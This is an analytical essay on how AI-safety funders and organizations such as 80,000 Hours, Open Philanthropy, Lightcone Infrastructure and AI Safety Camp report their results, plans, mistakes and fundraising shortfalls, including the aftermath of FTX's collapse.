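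Two of the programmes report what people went on to do. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, though some of them would have found the same opportunity elsewhere. Its headhunters, who send employers lists of candidates, had carried out 491 searches since 2023 and knew of 24 placements that their searches had affected. In 15 cases from 2025, the employer had not been considering the person, and the person had not applied any other way. These cases are the best evidence in the review that the programme caused a hire, because the employer can confirm them, but they don't show whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good.

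80,000 Hours was not raising money when it wrote the review and considered not publishing one. It kept the review short and warned that this made it "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", partly because problems are harder to write about clearly. The review was less critical than the earlier ones even though 80,000 Hours was not seeking donations, which suggests that fundraising is not the only reason organizations dwell on their successes. But 80,000 Hours also claimed less in this review, with no multiple of its costs and no 23-fold growth, so there is less to correct.

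The review also shows that 80,000 Hours was still testing its own programmes. It had spent $4.8 million on advertising and sponsorship over two and a half years, with results that generally met its expectations. In the second quarter of 2025 it analysed the impact, found that the advertisements were not attracting promising people as cheaply as it wanted, and decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. It described the analysis as internal and gave only the conclusion, so donors can't check the cost per person that persuaded it.

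## How funders and university centres report on themselves

80,000 Hours corrected its figures after its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, checked them. Only Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funders and founding board members, have comparable power over Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that "recommended" in its annual reports means that a staff member proposed a grant and that he and Tuna approved it. Tuna had therefore agreed to the grants before the public read about them, and Open Philanthropy did not need the reports to persuade her to pay.

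### What the early reports counted

The early reports were mostly about how much money was given out. Open Philanthropy put its grants for 2015 at under $20 million. For 2016 they came to more than $100 million, not counting gifts to GiveWell's top charities, Karnofsky said at an Open Philanthropy event in June 2017. The increase met Open Philanthropy's main goal for 2016, which was to give away more money. But grants are a cost, and if MIRI had announced a fivefold increase in its spending, its donors would have asked what they were getting for it. Open Philanthropy said that in most cases it was too early to see any impact.

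In its plans for 2016, Open Philanthropy called AI risk a major priority, named the staff who would work on it, and said it expected to finish separating from GiveWell. A year later, it admitted that the separation had taken longer than expected and was not finished. It set a new date of mid-2017, which it met.

In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky quoted the previous year's plans passage by passage and put the results under each, which made the report unusually easy to check. He had guessed that four causes (AI, biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare) would receive $70–90 million between them, and they received about $95 million. About $40 million of this went to AI, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. Without that grant, the total would have been about $65 million, below his range instead of above it. He had warned that he could not know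 what opportunities would come up, so this was not a bad forecast.

Open Philanthropy did less well on goals that it could not meet by giving away money. A "major goal" for 2017 was to reach and publish clearer views on how to divide its money between people alive today, animals and the prevention of global catastrophes. Karnofsky reported that this had proved "quite complex" and could take many years. He considered the goal of choosing focus areas in scientific research "largely achieved (in spirit)". The original wording of both goals was on the same page, so readers could compare it with his assessments.

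*Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, by Karnofsky, kept the format but gave readers less to compare. Open Philanthropy's only plan for AI in 2018 had been to continue making grants, as part of a target of well over $100 million for six programmes. It met the target, but could have done so while cutting back, because the same six had received more than $130 million in 2017. The largest AI grant launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Karnofsky gave no total for AI, so the report doesn't show whether spending on it rose or fell.

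Self-evaluation went more slowly. In 2017 Open Philanthropy completed an internal review of the impact of its AI grants and the lessons learned, and Karnofsky wrote that it might publish a summary. In 2018 the criminal justice and farm animal teams produced their own reviews. Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy had not yet published summaries of those two, and did not mention the AI review. He planned a new impact evaluation team instead, and hoped that by 2020 Open Philanthropy would have a much better idea of what one or two sets of grants had achieved. It may have kept the reviews private because internal reviews can be blunter than public ones. But this meant the annual reports gave its 2017 spending on AI without its staff's assessment of the results.

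### Karnofsky's three changes of mind

Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) discusses errors of judgement rather than missed plans. The three issues are the risks of advanced AI, the effective altruism community, and what makes an idea promising. Open Philanthropy files the post, a summary of its much longer essay *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, under "Notable Lessons".

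Karnofsky's early view of AI rested on the lack of experts who endorsed MIRI's arguments. He assumed that an important topic would have a community of qualified experts, and that if they were ignoring MIRI they probably had strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reasons for dismissing it.

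The biggest change came with *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's. He would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, who later founded CHAI, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky also saw no researcher use his own 2012 argument that developers could build AI as a tool. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought about the issues more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

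Karnofsky's other two changes of mind followed a similar pattern. He had thought that the people who later formed the effective altruism community were interesting, but too fond of abstract argument and bad at running organizations. By 2016 he thought they had been right about AI early on, and that their organizations were better run than he had expected. He had also believed that good ideas nearly always come from "feedback loops", in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science persuaded him that some people had succeeded mostly by careful reasoning. He still thought that feedback was very valuable and that much of the effective altruism community gave it too little weight.

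This admission is better than most because Karnofsky described his old belief precisely enough for readers to see what had contradicted it. He also volunteered a possible source of bias, which was that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who was much closer to the effective altruism community. Karnofsky considered his changing social circle a minor influence.

But all three changes favoured work that Open Philanthropy had recently begun to fund. A funder that says it was too sceptical about AI risk is also making a case for its AI grants. The third change also affected how others could judge Open Philanthropy, because a funder that expects less feedback from its projects has less reason to show early results. Still, Karnofsky could choose causes more or less freely, and the reasons he gave are specific and mostly easy to check, so none of this means that he changed his mind for convenience.

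The section "To what extent was I mistaken?" is less satisfying. Karnofsky used "mistaken" to mean roughly that he could easily have changed his mind sooner, or that he had kept his views out of stubbornness, concern for status or bad logic, and he did not feel that this was so. His definition excludes the ordinary mistake of being wrong for several years despite being honest and careful. He did concede that others had understood more than he had with comparable effort, and that his new views might be just as flawed as the old ones.

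### Reports under Berger

Alexander Berger became the sole chief executive in 2023. He writes more about regrets in his reports than Karnofsky did, but he does not quote the previous year's plans. Open Philanthropy had twelve programmes by then, so a full comparison would have been long. Readers who want one must assemble it from *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The table lists his plans beside Karnofsky's.

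| Year | Plan for AI | Result in the next report |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Spend about as much as in 2016 | About $40M, including $30M for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Continue making grants | No total given |
| 2024 | Make 10 to 15 hires for catastrophic risks, AI included, and roughly double spending on them over a few years | About $50M for technical AI safety, which Berger called "too slow" |
| 2025 | Grant at least $40M through a call for technical safety proposals | $157M for technical AI safety from all sources |

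The 2024 plan grew out of Berger's conclusion that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly. Between 2019 and 2022, its grants to reduce global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff only doubled, so each staff member was handling about three and a half times as much money. Berger planned to hire more people at senior level.

A year later, Berger reported that a search for a senior technical AI safety hire had failed and that Open Philanthropy was "playing catchup". He attributed the slow spending to difficulty finding qualified senior people and disappointing results from earlier technical grants. He also thought that he and his colleagues had been slow to notice that more capable AI was making technical safety research more useful. Total staff still grew from just over 100 to nearly 150.

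The next report left out other parts of the 2024 plan. In March 2024, Howie Lempel, the interim head of work on catastrophic risks, was expected to write a strategy for expanding that work, but the next report mentions neither him nor the strategy. Berger wrote that everyone on the leadership team except himself and the new president, Emily Oehlsen, had changed since the previous year's post, and that some areas still lacked clear written strategies. He was candid about the disruption, but readers have to open the earlier post to find out who had left the team.

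Berger also changed his view of AI policy between the two reports. In the first, he cited new legislation, international meetings and government safety institutes as signs of a "sea change" in what was possible. In the second, he called policy progress in 2024 disappointing. California's governor had vetoed a safety bill, and an organized lobby against AI safety rules had appeared. Berger wrote that he had not predicted so much opposition, and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by going too far.

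The 2025 plan went much better. Coefficient Giving reported that its technical AI safety grantmaking had more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. The earlier report had rounded the 2024 figure to $50 million, but the 2025 total is more than triple that too. Berger wrote that the call for proposals had helped but didn't say how much it distributed, so readers can't check the $40 million target directly. Coefficient Giving almost certainly passed it, since the total rose by more than $100 million in one year.

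In the report on 2024, Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had probably been too slow to hire staff for information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft, and promised more effort. The 2025 letter does not return to the subject, so the funder's work in this area is harder to follow.

The report on 2024 also gives no total, though it lists many individual sums. Open Philanthropy gave more than $750 million in 2023, and Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50 percent above the 2024 figure. Unless the 2025 total was above $1.125 billion, 2024 must have been lower than 2023. The totals may not cover exactly the same things, and a fall would have been no scandal, since Berger had announced a cut in gifts to GiveWell's charities well beforehand. But someone who read only the 2024 report would not have known that giving might have fallen.

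In the 2025 letter, Berger also argued that early AI grants had paid off. His main example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019. MATS now runs several groups a year of around 100 people and says that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Like CFAR's figures, this one includes people who would have entered the field anyway, and a programme that accepts 4–7 percent of applicants is choosing people who were likely to do well. Berger picked MATS because it had succeeded. To judge the early grants as a group, a reader would also need to know how many came to nothing. (He disclosed in a note that his wife had recently joined MATS as a research manager.)

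In a 2026 interview, Berger said the early bets on AI "look quite prescient" (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He was mostly praising his colleagues. He had worked on global health for years and doubted that AI deserved so much attention. In the 2025 letter, he admitted that people who expected rapid progress had forecast it much better than he had. That makes his verdict more believable than one from a colleague who had always championed the AI grants, though he also co-founded the organization that made them and now runs it.

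The letter warned that AI giving might not increase much in 2026, because some teams would spend time starting new organizations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. Smith reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes. If the next annual report gives a figure comparable to the $157 million, it should show whether AI giving grew too.

### The OpenAI grant

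Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 made up three-quarters of the funder's AI giving that year and came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. His annual report mentions the grant in part of one line. The reports on 2018, 2023, 2024 and 2025 don't list it among their achievements or regrets. The 2025 letter dates Coefficient Giving's AI safety work to "seven years before the launch of ChatGPT" but doesn't add that the organization had helped fund OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT.

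A funder has no obligation to mention an old grant every year, and this one has long been small relative to OpenAI's funding. Judging the grant publicly would also be awkward. Claiming credit for OpenAI's safety research would invite questions about its part in speeding up AI development, and calling the grant a mistake would offend a company that uses benchmarks Open Philanthropy paid for. The annual reports don't show whether any of this influenced Berger, or whether he and his colleagues consider the grant a success.

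In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, to help pay for a round of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) reviewed the grant after the projects had been running for a year and a half. It asked whether the round had produced the expected benefits, which projects had received money because of its grant, and what it had learned. The second question is about the counterfactual, which 80,000 Hours found hard to estimate. A similar review of the OpenAI grant, which was about 25 times as large, would be much more useful.

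### Who has to be persuaded?

Tuna and Moskovitz can ask Open Philanthropy's staff anything they like. In the organization's earliest days, staff got grants approved by emailing Tuna. Berger wrote in 2024 that both had become more involved again, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect their input. He reminded readers that Open Philanthropy only recommends grants and does not control the couple's money. An annual public post adds little to what the couple already know, so Berger was probably writing mainly for other people.

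Job applicants are the most obvious audience. All three of Berger's reports ask readers to apply for jobs, and two offer $5,000 for a successful referral. Critics are another audience. By 2024 journalists were asking whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over AI policy, and Berger replied that its grantees disagreed profoundly with one another about the risks. Other philanthropists are a third. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on how we’re thinking about openness and information sharing*, hoped that funders would increasingly discuss their results and mistakes in public to help each other learn.

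Coefficient Giving now also wants other philanthropists' money. Karnofsky called outreach to other donors a relatively low priority for both 2018 and 2019. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15 percent of the total in 2024 and roughly a fifth, or over $200 million, in 2025. Over the same period, Berger's reports have come to look more like fundraising appeals. The report on 2024 opens with a list of successes and invites people who want advice on giving at least $1 million a year to get in touch. Staff compiled the 2025 letter's list of "biggest wins" for the change of name that November, which was partly meant to attract more donors.

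Berger admitted that the AI spending had been too slow even as he invited new donors, in the same report, to get in touch. That is an easy mistake for a funder to admit, because it doesn't embarrass any grantee and it suggests that the cause deserves more money.

Among the readers of a funder's reports, grantees have the most to lose. Staff at the Future of Life Institute reviewed the retrospective on their grant before it was published. Open Philanthropy also let AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, review its page on a $100,000 grant to the project. This kind of review catches factual errors but makes blunt criticism harder to write. Because Open Philanthropy is such a large funder in this field, one harsh sentence from it could drive away a small group's other donors.

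This may explain why Berger named none of the technical AI safety grants that had disappointed him. MIRI, one of the grantees, had announced in 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed, but readers can't tell whether he was thinking of MIRI. In these reports, Open Philanthropy admitted its own management errors at least as readily as MIRI and CFAR admitted theirs in their appeals, but it was much more reluctant to say which of the projects it funded had failed.

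The clearest exception is Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford that Open Philanthropy helped a charity buy as an events venue. Open Philanthropy approved the grant when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was promising very large sums to the same causes. After FTX collapsed in 2022, the grant no longer met Open Philanthropy's standard, and the funder asked the charity to sell the house. Berger defended the bet itself, arguing that when a funder's expected resources halve, some of its past grants should look poor. But he thought he should have objected at the time, as co-chief executive, because the "effective altruist castle" had damaged the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it.

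Berger admitted an error of his own, whereas Muehlhauser at the Singularity Institute had admitted a predecessor's. Berger did not give the price of the house, which would have helped readers judge how bad the error was. Critics had been mocking the purchase for some time, so leaving it out would have looked worse than including it. Berger also described in detail how Open Philanthropy took two and a half years to act after commissioning a report on lead poisoning. This is a better test of his candour, because few outsiders would have noticed the delay. But it was another failure to spend soon enough, and it did not reflect badly on any grantee.

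In the report on 2024, Berger warned that Open Philanthropy's public grants database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. He said he might retire the database. He did not want to take credit for other people's gifts. Without the database, anyone tracking the AI grants would rely more on whichever totals the annual report included.

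### Centres inside universities

University centres write for a different audience. The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published its annual report for 2018 while it was part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI counted five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates and over ten research outputs, including a research agenda, academic papers and manuscripts. A university department would count the same things. Outsiders can check them more easily than the career changes that 80,000 Hours counts, because most of the work is available to read.

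A list of outputs can still give the wrong impression of a year's work. One of the papers GovAI listed, a survey of when researchers expected AI to exceed human performance, had been circulating since 2017. Another, *The Malicious Use of AI*, had authors at several institutions, including OpenAI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and each institution could list it in its own report. This is normal academic practice, but adding up several centres' outputs would count some papers more than once.

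GovAI also wanted its research to influence decisions, which a count of papers doesn't measure. Anderljung, its head of operations and policy engagement, described GovAI's purpose as helping humanity gain the benefits of AI and reduce the risks, partly by advising decision makers. He announced the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed readers to jobs at GovAI and offered to answer questions. The announcement was useful for reaching recruits, other researchers and the staff of funders, many of whom read the forum, though a university has little interest in a post like that.

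CHAI, at Berkeley, was unusual because Russell had helped to persuade its main early funder before the centre had anything to report. He did so by helping to change Karnofsky's mind about AI risk.

CHAI's progress toward its founding aim of making AI reliably beneficial is also difficult to report. Papers, and former students who go on to work in AI safety, show that a centre is productive and that its field is growing. But CHAI could publish many papers and train many safety researchers while the companies that build the most powerful systems ignored its ideas. It could also have influenced those companies in ways that a list of publications wouldn't show.

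A funder with several years of contact with a centre is better placed to judge this than a reader of the centre's reports. In the report on 2024, Berger mentioned that Open Philanthropy's staff predict the main results of the grants they approve and keep track of those predictions. For a centre like CHAI or GovAI, these records would show whether the work had met its funder's expectations. Open Philanthropy could publish the overall accuracy of its predictions about AI grants without naming any grantee, but its annual reports have not included that figure.

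## How setbacks are told

An organization that misses a public target or runs short of money usually has to tell its donors something about it. Six ways of presenting bad news recur in these documents.

| How the writer presents the setback | Example | What a donor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier managers caused it | In 2012 Muehlhauser conceded the Singularity Institute's past incompetence soon after he took over | Whether the new managers later admit failures of their own |
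| It was a sound bet that failed | 80,000 Hours left user data with a web-form company whose security it doubted, and the company suffered a breach a year later | Whether anyone estimated the risk beforehand |
| Priorities changed | In 2017 the career guide brought in no more plan changes than before, which 80,000 Hours found unsurprising because it had been promoting its coaching | Whether the priorities changed before the bad result |
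| Outside conditions caused it | AI Safety Camp wrote in 2023 that there were "now fewer funders" | Whether the funders who declined give the same reason |
| A miss appears beside a record | MIRI fell short of its 2025 target and called the campaign its largest ever | Whether both comparisons use the same measure |
| The setback is one of many small errors | 80,000 Hours' list for 2021–22 includes several slips in giving away free books | Which error on the list cost the most |

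Any of these explanations can be true, and the same event can often fit more than one. For example, 80,000 Hours could have presented dropping its growth target in 2017 as a change of priorities, without telling donors that anyone had planned badly. Instead, it listed the target as a mistake, saying that more thought about its plans and metrics would have exposed the problem months earlier.

### What makes an admission useful

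A useful admission gives the date of the error, its size, its cause, the people it affected and the earlier claim that readers should stop believing. The last detail matters most, because an admission can include the other four and still give donors no reason to change their minds. For example, 80,000 Hours gave a full account of a 2022 email that contained the wrong instructions for claiming a free book. About 3,250 people clicked through from it, and staff noticed the error and sent the correct instructions.

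In 2019, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had overstated its impact, perhaps by a factor of two. Donors had relied on its impact figures, so the admission gave them something to reconsider. MIRI said in 2020 that its main research programme had "largely failed", which was similarly useful, although MIRI didn't give the programme's cost.

Other admissions, at the opposite extreme, give no details. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made* begins by conceding that its work "has sometimes fallen short of the standards we have for ourselves". Just before this, it mentions how the organization has grown and changed, which makes the failures sound like a normal part of growth. The admission is a reasonable introduction to a list of specific mistakes, but on its own it would tell readers nothing they could use.

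### Fifty-two mistakes

The mistakes page that 80,000 Hours kept from 2012 to early 2023 has 52 entries, counting seven short items from 2018 separately. In the table, "strategy" covers decisions about what to work on, whom to hire and where to be based. "Fact or measurement" covers wrong figures, bad advice and statements that misled readers. "Office matters" includes accounts, forms and unanswered email.

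| Review | Strategy | Fact or measurement | Office matters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 to March 2013 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2013–14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2014–15 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 2016 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2017 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2018 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 2019 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2020 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2021–22 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 20 | 13 | 52 |

Several entries could fit more than one column, and the totals are a poor guide to how well each year went. The earliest reviews link to longer lists elsewhere. A few entries cover events that 80,000 Hours did not consider mistakes, such as the data breach. Still, three-quarters of the entries are about strategy or about facts and measurement, so most of the page is substantive.

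About half of the entries under fact or measurement describe readers misunderstanding 80,000 Hours. They thought it wanted most people to earn money and donate it, or that it considered only jobs at effective altruism organizations worth having. A 2017 entry is titled "People misunderstand our views on career capital" (the skills, connections and reputation that help someone later in a career). Although the title attributes the mistake to readers, 80,000 Hours concedes in the text that its career guide had put too much emphasis on flexible skills and had led some people towards consulting.

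Only three entries on 80,000 Hours' list of known mistakes correct figures behind its claims of impact, and one of those corrects a figure that was too low. The list omits the wrong cost total in the 2017 review, possibly because staff never noticed it.

The office errors often come with the most exact figures. 80,000 Hours left about 70 emails unanswered for up to six months in 2016, and in 2017 it spent $5,000, or about 0.7 percent of its budget, on unneeded web hosting. The entry that may be the most serious is only two sentences long. Some time before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of certain biology research. The person being advised published some of it to advance their career, and later regretted this because it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours gave no exact date and described no change to its advising. It had good reason to omit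 details that could lead someone else to the research, but it could have explained how it now handles such cases.

At the end of 2020, 80,000 Hours underestimated how much it needed to raise from donors to have twelve months of runway at the end of 2022. Salaries rose by 15 percent instead of the 7 percent it had expected, and it had overlooked growth in office costs. It decided to raise another $1.25 million in the middle of 2022. The accounting software that estimated its reserves had also failed in 2021, and staff took some months to notice.

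The page is most valuable when an entry follows up on an earlier promise. In December 2017, 80,000 Hours planned to publish an article in January correcting its views on career capital. A year later it admitted that it had drafted two articles but hadn't published either, while the old one continued to mislead people. Diversity got less follow-up. 80,000 Hours first called its lack of diversity a problem in 2014, when its full-time core team was three white men. By the end of 2017 the team was seven white men, and it made hiring at least one person from an underrepresented group a top priority for 2018. The entries for 2018 don't mention diversity, so the page doesn't show whether it succeeded.

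### Bankman-Fried

Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, 80,000 Hours presented FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a model of "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) and interviewed him on its podcast. On its mistakes page, it called featuring him so prominently "a mistake we deeply regret". It removed most references to him, kept his profile and the podcast page online with notes about the collapse, and changed how it vets such stories. Brenton Mayer, the interim chief executive of 80,000 Hours at the time, wrote that the organization deeply regretted trusting Bankman-Fried.

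The apology is clear, and keeping the old profile lets readers see what 80,000 Hours had praised. But 80,000 Hours didn't describe its old vetting or its new procedure, so readers can't judge the remedy. It had already admitted to poor vetting in its 2014–15 review, after publishing a reader's favourable interview about multi-level marketing and taking it down within an hour. That mistake was much easier to avoid than the FTX one, since ordinary vetting of a profile would probably not have uncovered a fraud that FTX's own investors had missed.

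80,000 Hours also left out a conflict of interest. The encyclopedia article *80,000 Hours* lists Bankman-Fried among the organization's significant individual donors, but the entry about him doesn't mention a donation. He was the most famous example of earning to give, so 80,000 Hours had an obvious reason to feature him as a role model whether or not he gave it money. It should still have told readers that he was a donor.

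Effective Ventures, the group of charities that 80,000 Hours belonged to until it became independent, had a much larger financial problem. *Habryka's quick takes* reported that the group's American arm had asked a court to approve a settlement with FTX's estate for $22.5 million, all the money it had received in 2022. Someone replied that the money was already secured and none of the projects would have to contribute.

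### Too focused on AI?

In 2020, 80,000 Hours listed as one of its mistakes that, from about 2017 to 2019, it had led its most engaged readers to believe it was much more focused on AI than it was. As an example, it quoted a forum post that described it as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety".

In early 2020 Mayer informally polled several highly engaged members of the effective altruism community about 80,000 Hours' views, then asked the staff what they actually thought. The community members believed that 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times more highly than it did. They also thought it wanted about twice as large a share of the community working on AI as it actually wanted. The sample was small, but this comparison was still better than guessing.

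80,000 Hours responded by publishing broader lists of careers and problems, and a podcast episode on concerns about the focus on AI. It decided against a blunt post telling most people not to work on AI, because an earlier correction about earning to give had gone too far. By July 2022 it had added a note saying its recent content probably gave AI too little emphasis. Less than three years later, it made the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence its main focus.

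The 2020 admission can still be true, since an organization can be misunderstood one year and change its mind five years later, and AI had advanced a great deal in between. But the readers who had supposedly misjudged 80,000 Hours in 2019 turned out to be largely right about its later direction. The mistakes page stops before the change, so someone who reads only that page would get the opposite impression.

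80,000 Hours last updated the page in early 2023 and no longer actively maintains it. It says that it still reflects on its mistakes internally, and that its organizational reviews are now the best source for its public thinking about its activities. The latest review covers 2023 to mid-2025, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it has a positive slant. The Centre for Effective Altruism has also stopped actively maintaining its page.

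80,000 Hours gave no reason for stopping. The page must have taken a lot of staff time, and the legal claims that followed FTX's collapse gave charities a reason to be careful about admitting mistakes in public, but both explanations are guesses. A review can cover mistakes just as well if its author chooses to, but a standing list with a heading for each year makes a missing year obvious.

### Lightcone after FTX

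Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, expanded while FTX's money was available. It bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it, and opened it as a conference venue called Lighthaven. FTX never paid for the venue directly but encouraged Lightcone to "expand aggressively". After FTX collapsed, Lightcone published three fundraising appeals in which its survival was in doubt.

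| Appeal | Sum sought | What could happen without it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $3M–$6M | In the worst case, default on its loan and sell the hotel | Survived, with two gifts of $1M that year |
| November 2024 | $3M | Run out of money during 2025 | Raised about what it needed |
| December 2025 | About $2M, with a goal of $3M | Close if it raised less than $1.4M | At least $1.46M by June 2026 |

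Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote the first appeal, *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* (habryka, 2023). The original text mentions only briefly that FTX's collapse had made money tight. When a reader asked how he would spend the money, he added that between nothing and $4 million might go to "clawbacks", demands from FTX's creditors for the return of its gifts. He thought Lightcone "morally" owed about $1.5 million.

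Another reader warned that saying this in public might encourage people to sue. Habryka answered that he had thought about it for a few hours, consulted others and decided to say it anyway. He had stated how large the problem was, what caused it and what it meant for donors, whose gifts might go to FTX's creditors. His account proved accurate, since Lightcone later settled for $1.7 million.

Lightcone Infrastructure described the settlement in its next appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). It had about $200,000 in the bank. It had given up about half of what it received from FTX and spent another 15 percent on legal fees, which implies that it received roughly $3.4 million and paid its lawyers about $500,000. Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent organization advanced the money for the settlement. In return, Tallinn would pay only half of any future grants that SFF's advisers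 recommended for Lightcone, until he had held back $1.29 million.

Lightcone attributed the rest of the shortfall to outside conditions. Good Ventures would no longer accept Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund it, which Lightcone said was out of concern for Moskovitz's reputation. Lightcone also said that none of its past funders had come to think it less cost-effective.

Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of the grants to Lightcone, partly confirmed this in a comment on the 2024 appeal. He wrote that LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, but that Open Philanthropy had never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, and he was "not sure where we would have landed". He also suspected that the value of extra money fell faster for LessWrong than for many other grantees. So Lightcone was right that the decision had not been about merit,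 though it might have lost some of the money anyway.

Another part of the explanation changed within a year. In 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure said the EA Infrastructure Fund could not support it because Habryka's work for a related fund created a conflict of interest. In mid-2025, the EA Infrastructure Fund helped Lightcone make an overdue $1 million interest payment.

Habryka defended Lighthaven as a good bet. In an earlier estimate, Lightcone Infrastructure put the net cost at about $2.5 million:

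$3 million of grants + $1.5 million of operating losses − $2 million saved on other offices = $2.5 million

This assumes that the property was worth the $20 million Lightcone owed on it. Habryka used that figure because the property was hard to value. If it was worth 10 percent less, the cost rises to $4.5 million. Sceptics can work this out because Habryka published his calculation. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, called the 2024 account "wonderfully transparent", though he questioned how much the organization had spent.

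In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure warned that it might close, but also reported that LessWrong had almost twice as many users as in previous years and that its venue, Lighthaven, had had its busiest year. Lighthaven had "got pretty close to breaking even", with a loss of about $400,000. A year earlier, Lightcone had projected that the venue would break even exactly. Revenue was about $600,000 higher than projected, but costs were about $1 million higher. Lightcone's overall net spending was still almost exactly as planned.

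The appeal also included criticism from Mikhail Samin, who advised against giving. He claimed that some donors regretted their gifts and that running LessWrong should cost much less than Lightcone spent. Lightcone also reprinted a reader's suggestion that staff halve their salaries, which averaged about $230,000. Few organizations include such criticism in a request for money. Most of the other opinions Lightcone chose were favourable, but donors could at least see the objections.

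Lightcone withdrew no claim about the value of its work in any of the three appeals. In 2024 Habryka thought, though not very confidently, that no organization had been more cost-effective at reducing the danger from AI over the previous five years. But he conceded that the wider community Lightcone serves might have done about as much harm as good. Donors got a detailed account of why Lightcone was short of money, but had to judge for themselves whether its largest project had been worth the risk.

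By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in gifts through one donation site alone, just above the $1.4 million Lightcone needed to avoid closing.

### "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"

AI Safety Camp had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. It brings together newcomers to AI safety to work on research projects, mostly online. In its December 2023 appeal, it said that it had frozen $255,000 after FTX's collapse in case the creditors wanted it back. In June it had also frozen a year's salary for three staff. One had to leave, and the other two, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth camp as volunteers.

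The appeal included a "premortem", a list of reasons why the project might fail. Besides the shortage of funders, the organizers blamed themselves for spending little time explaining their views to the funders who remained. They also reported that the person who had assessed them for SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in AI safety, had been too busy to evaluate them again and guessed that most of their projects did not interest him much. This was more useful to donors than just saying that money was scarce, because donors learned that a funder had doubts about the work.

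On 24 January 2024 the organizers published a much shorter post, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. AI Safety Camp needed $28,000 to run a minimal tenth camp. Donors had offered $7,000 through a funding site, which would return the money unless another $21,000 arrived. The organizers believed they would get the donations if more people knew about their situation. They didn't repeat the assessor's doubts.

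A reader suspected that funders might have had a good reason to decline and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. The assessor, Habryka, whose own organization was also struggling to replace its funders, answered in the comments. He still thought well of the earlier camps, but he had been "unexcited about almost all the research directions and research leads" for a more recent one and had recommended against a grant. Outside conditions were therefore only part of the explanation. Ellen thanked him and noted that until then the organizers could pass on only his brief guess to donors.

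The camp also had good evidence in its favour. One donor, who had given €5,000, wrote that without the camp he might never have become an AI safety researcher. Four of the six people on his team at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had attended a camp. The organizers had also commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, which gave a preliminary estimate that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000. But the estimate was based on past camps, and Habryka objected that the projects had since become worse.

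In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ellen also made an admission that was missing from both appeals. Critics had pointed to essays he had shared by a writer who argues that nobody can ever make advanced AI safe. Ellen conceded that he should not have shared some of them, because they were unpolished and had caused friction. Elsewhere he acknowledged that his public attacks on Open Philanthropy had probably not helped the camp to get money. Ellen was still in charge when he admitted these mistakes, which plausibly affected the camp's income.

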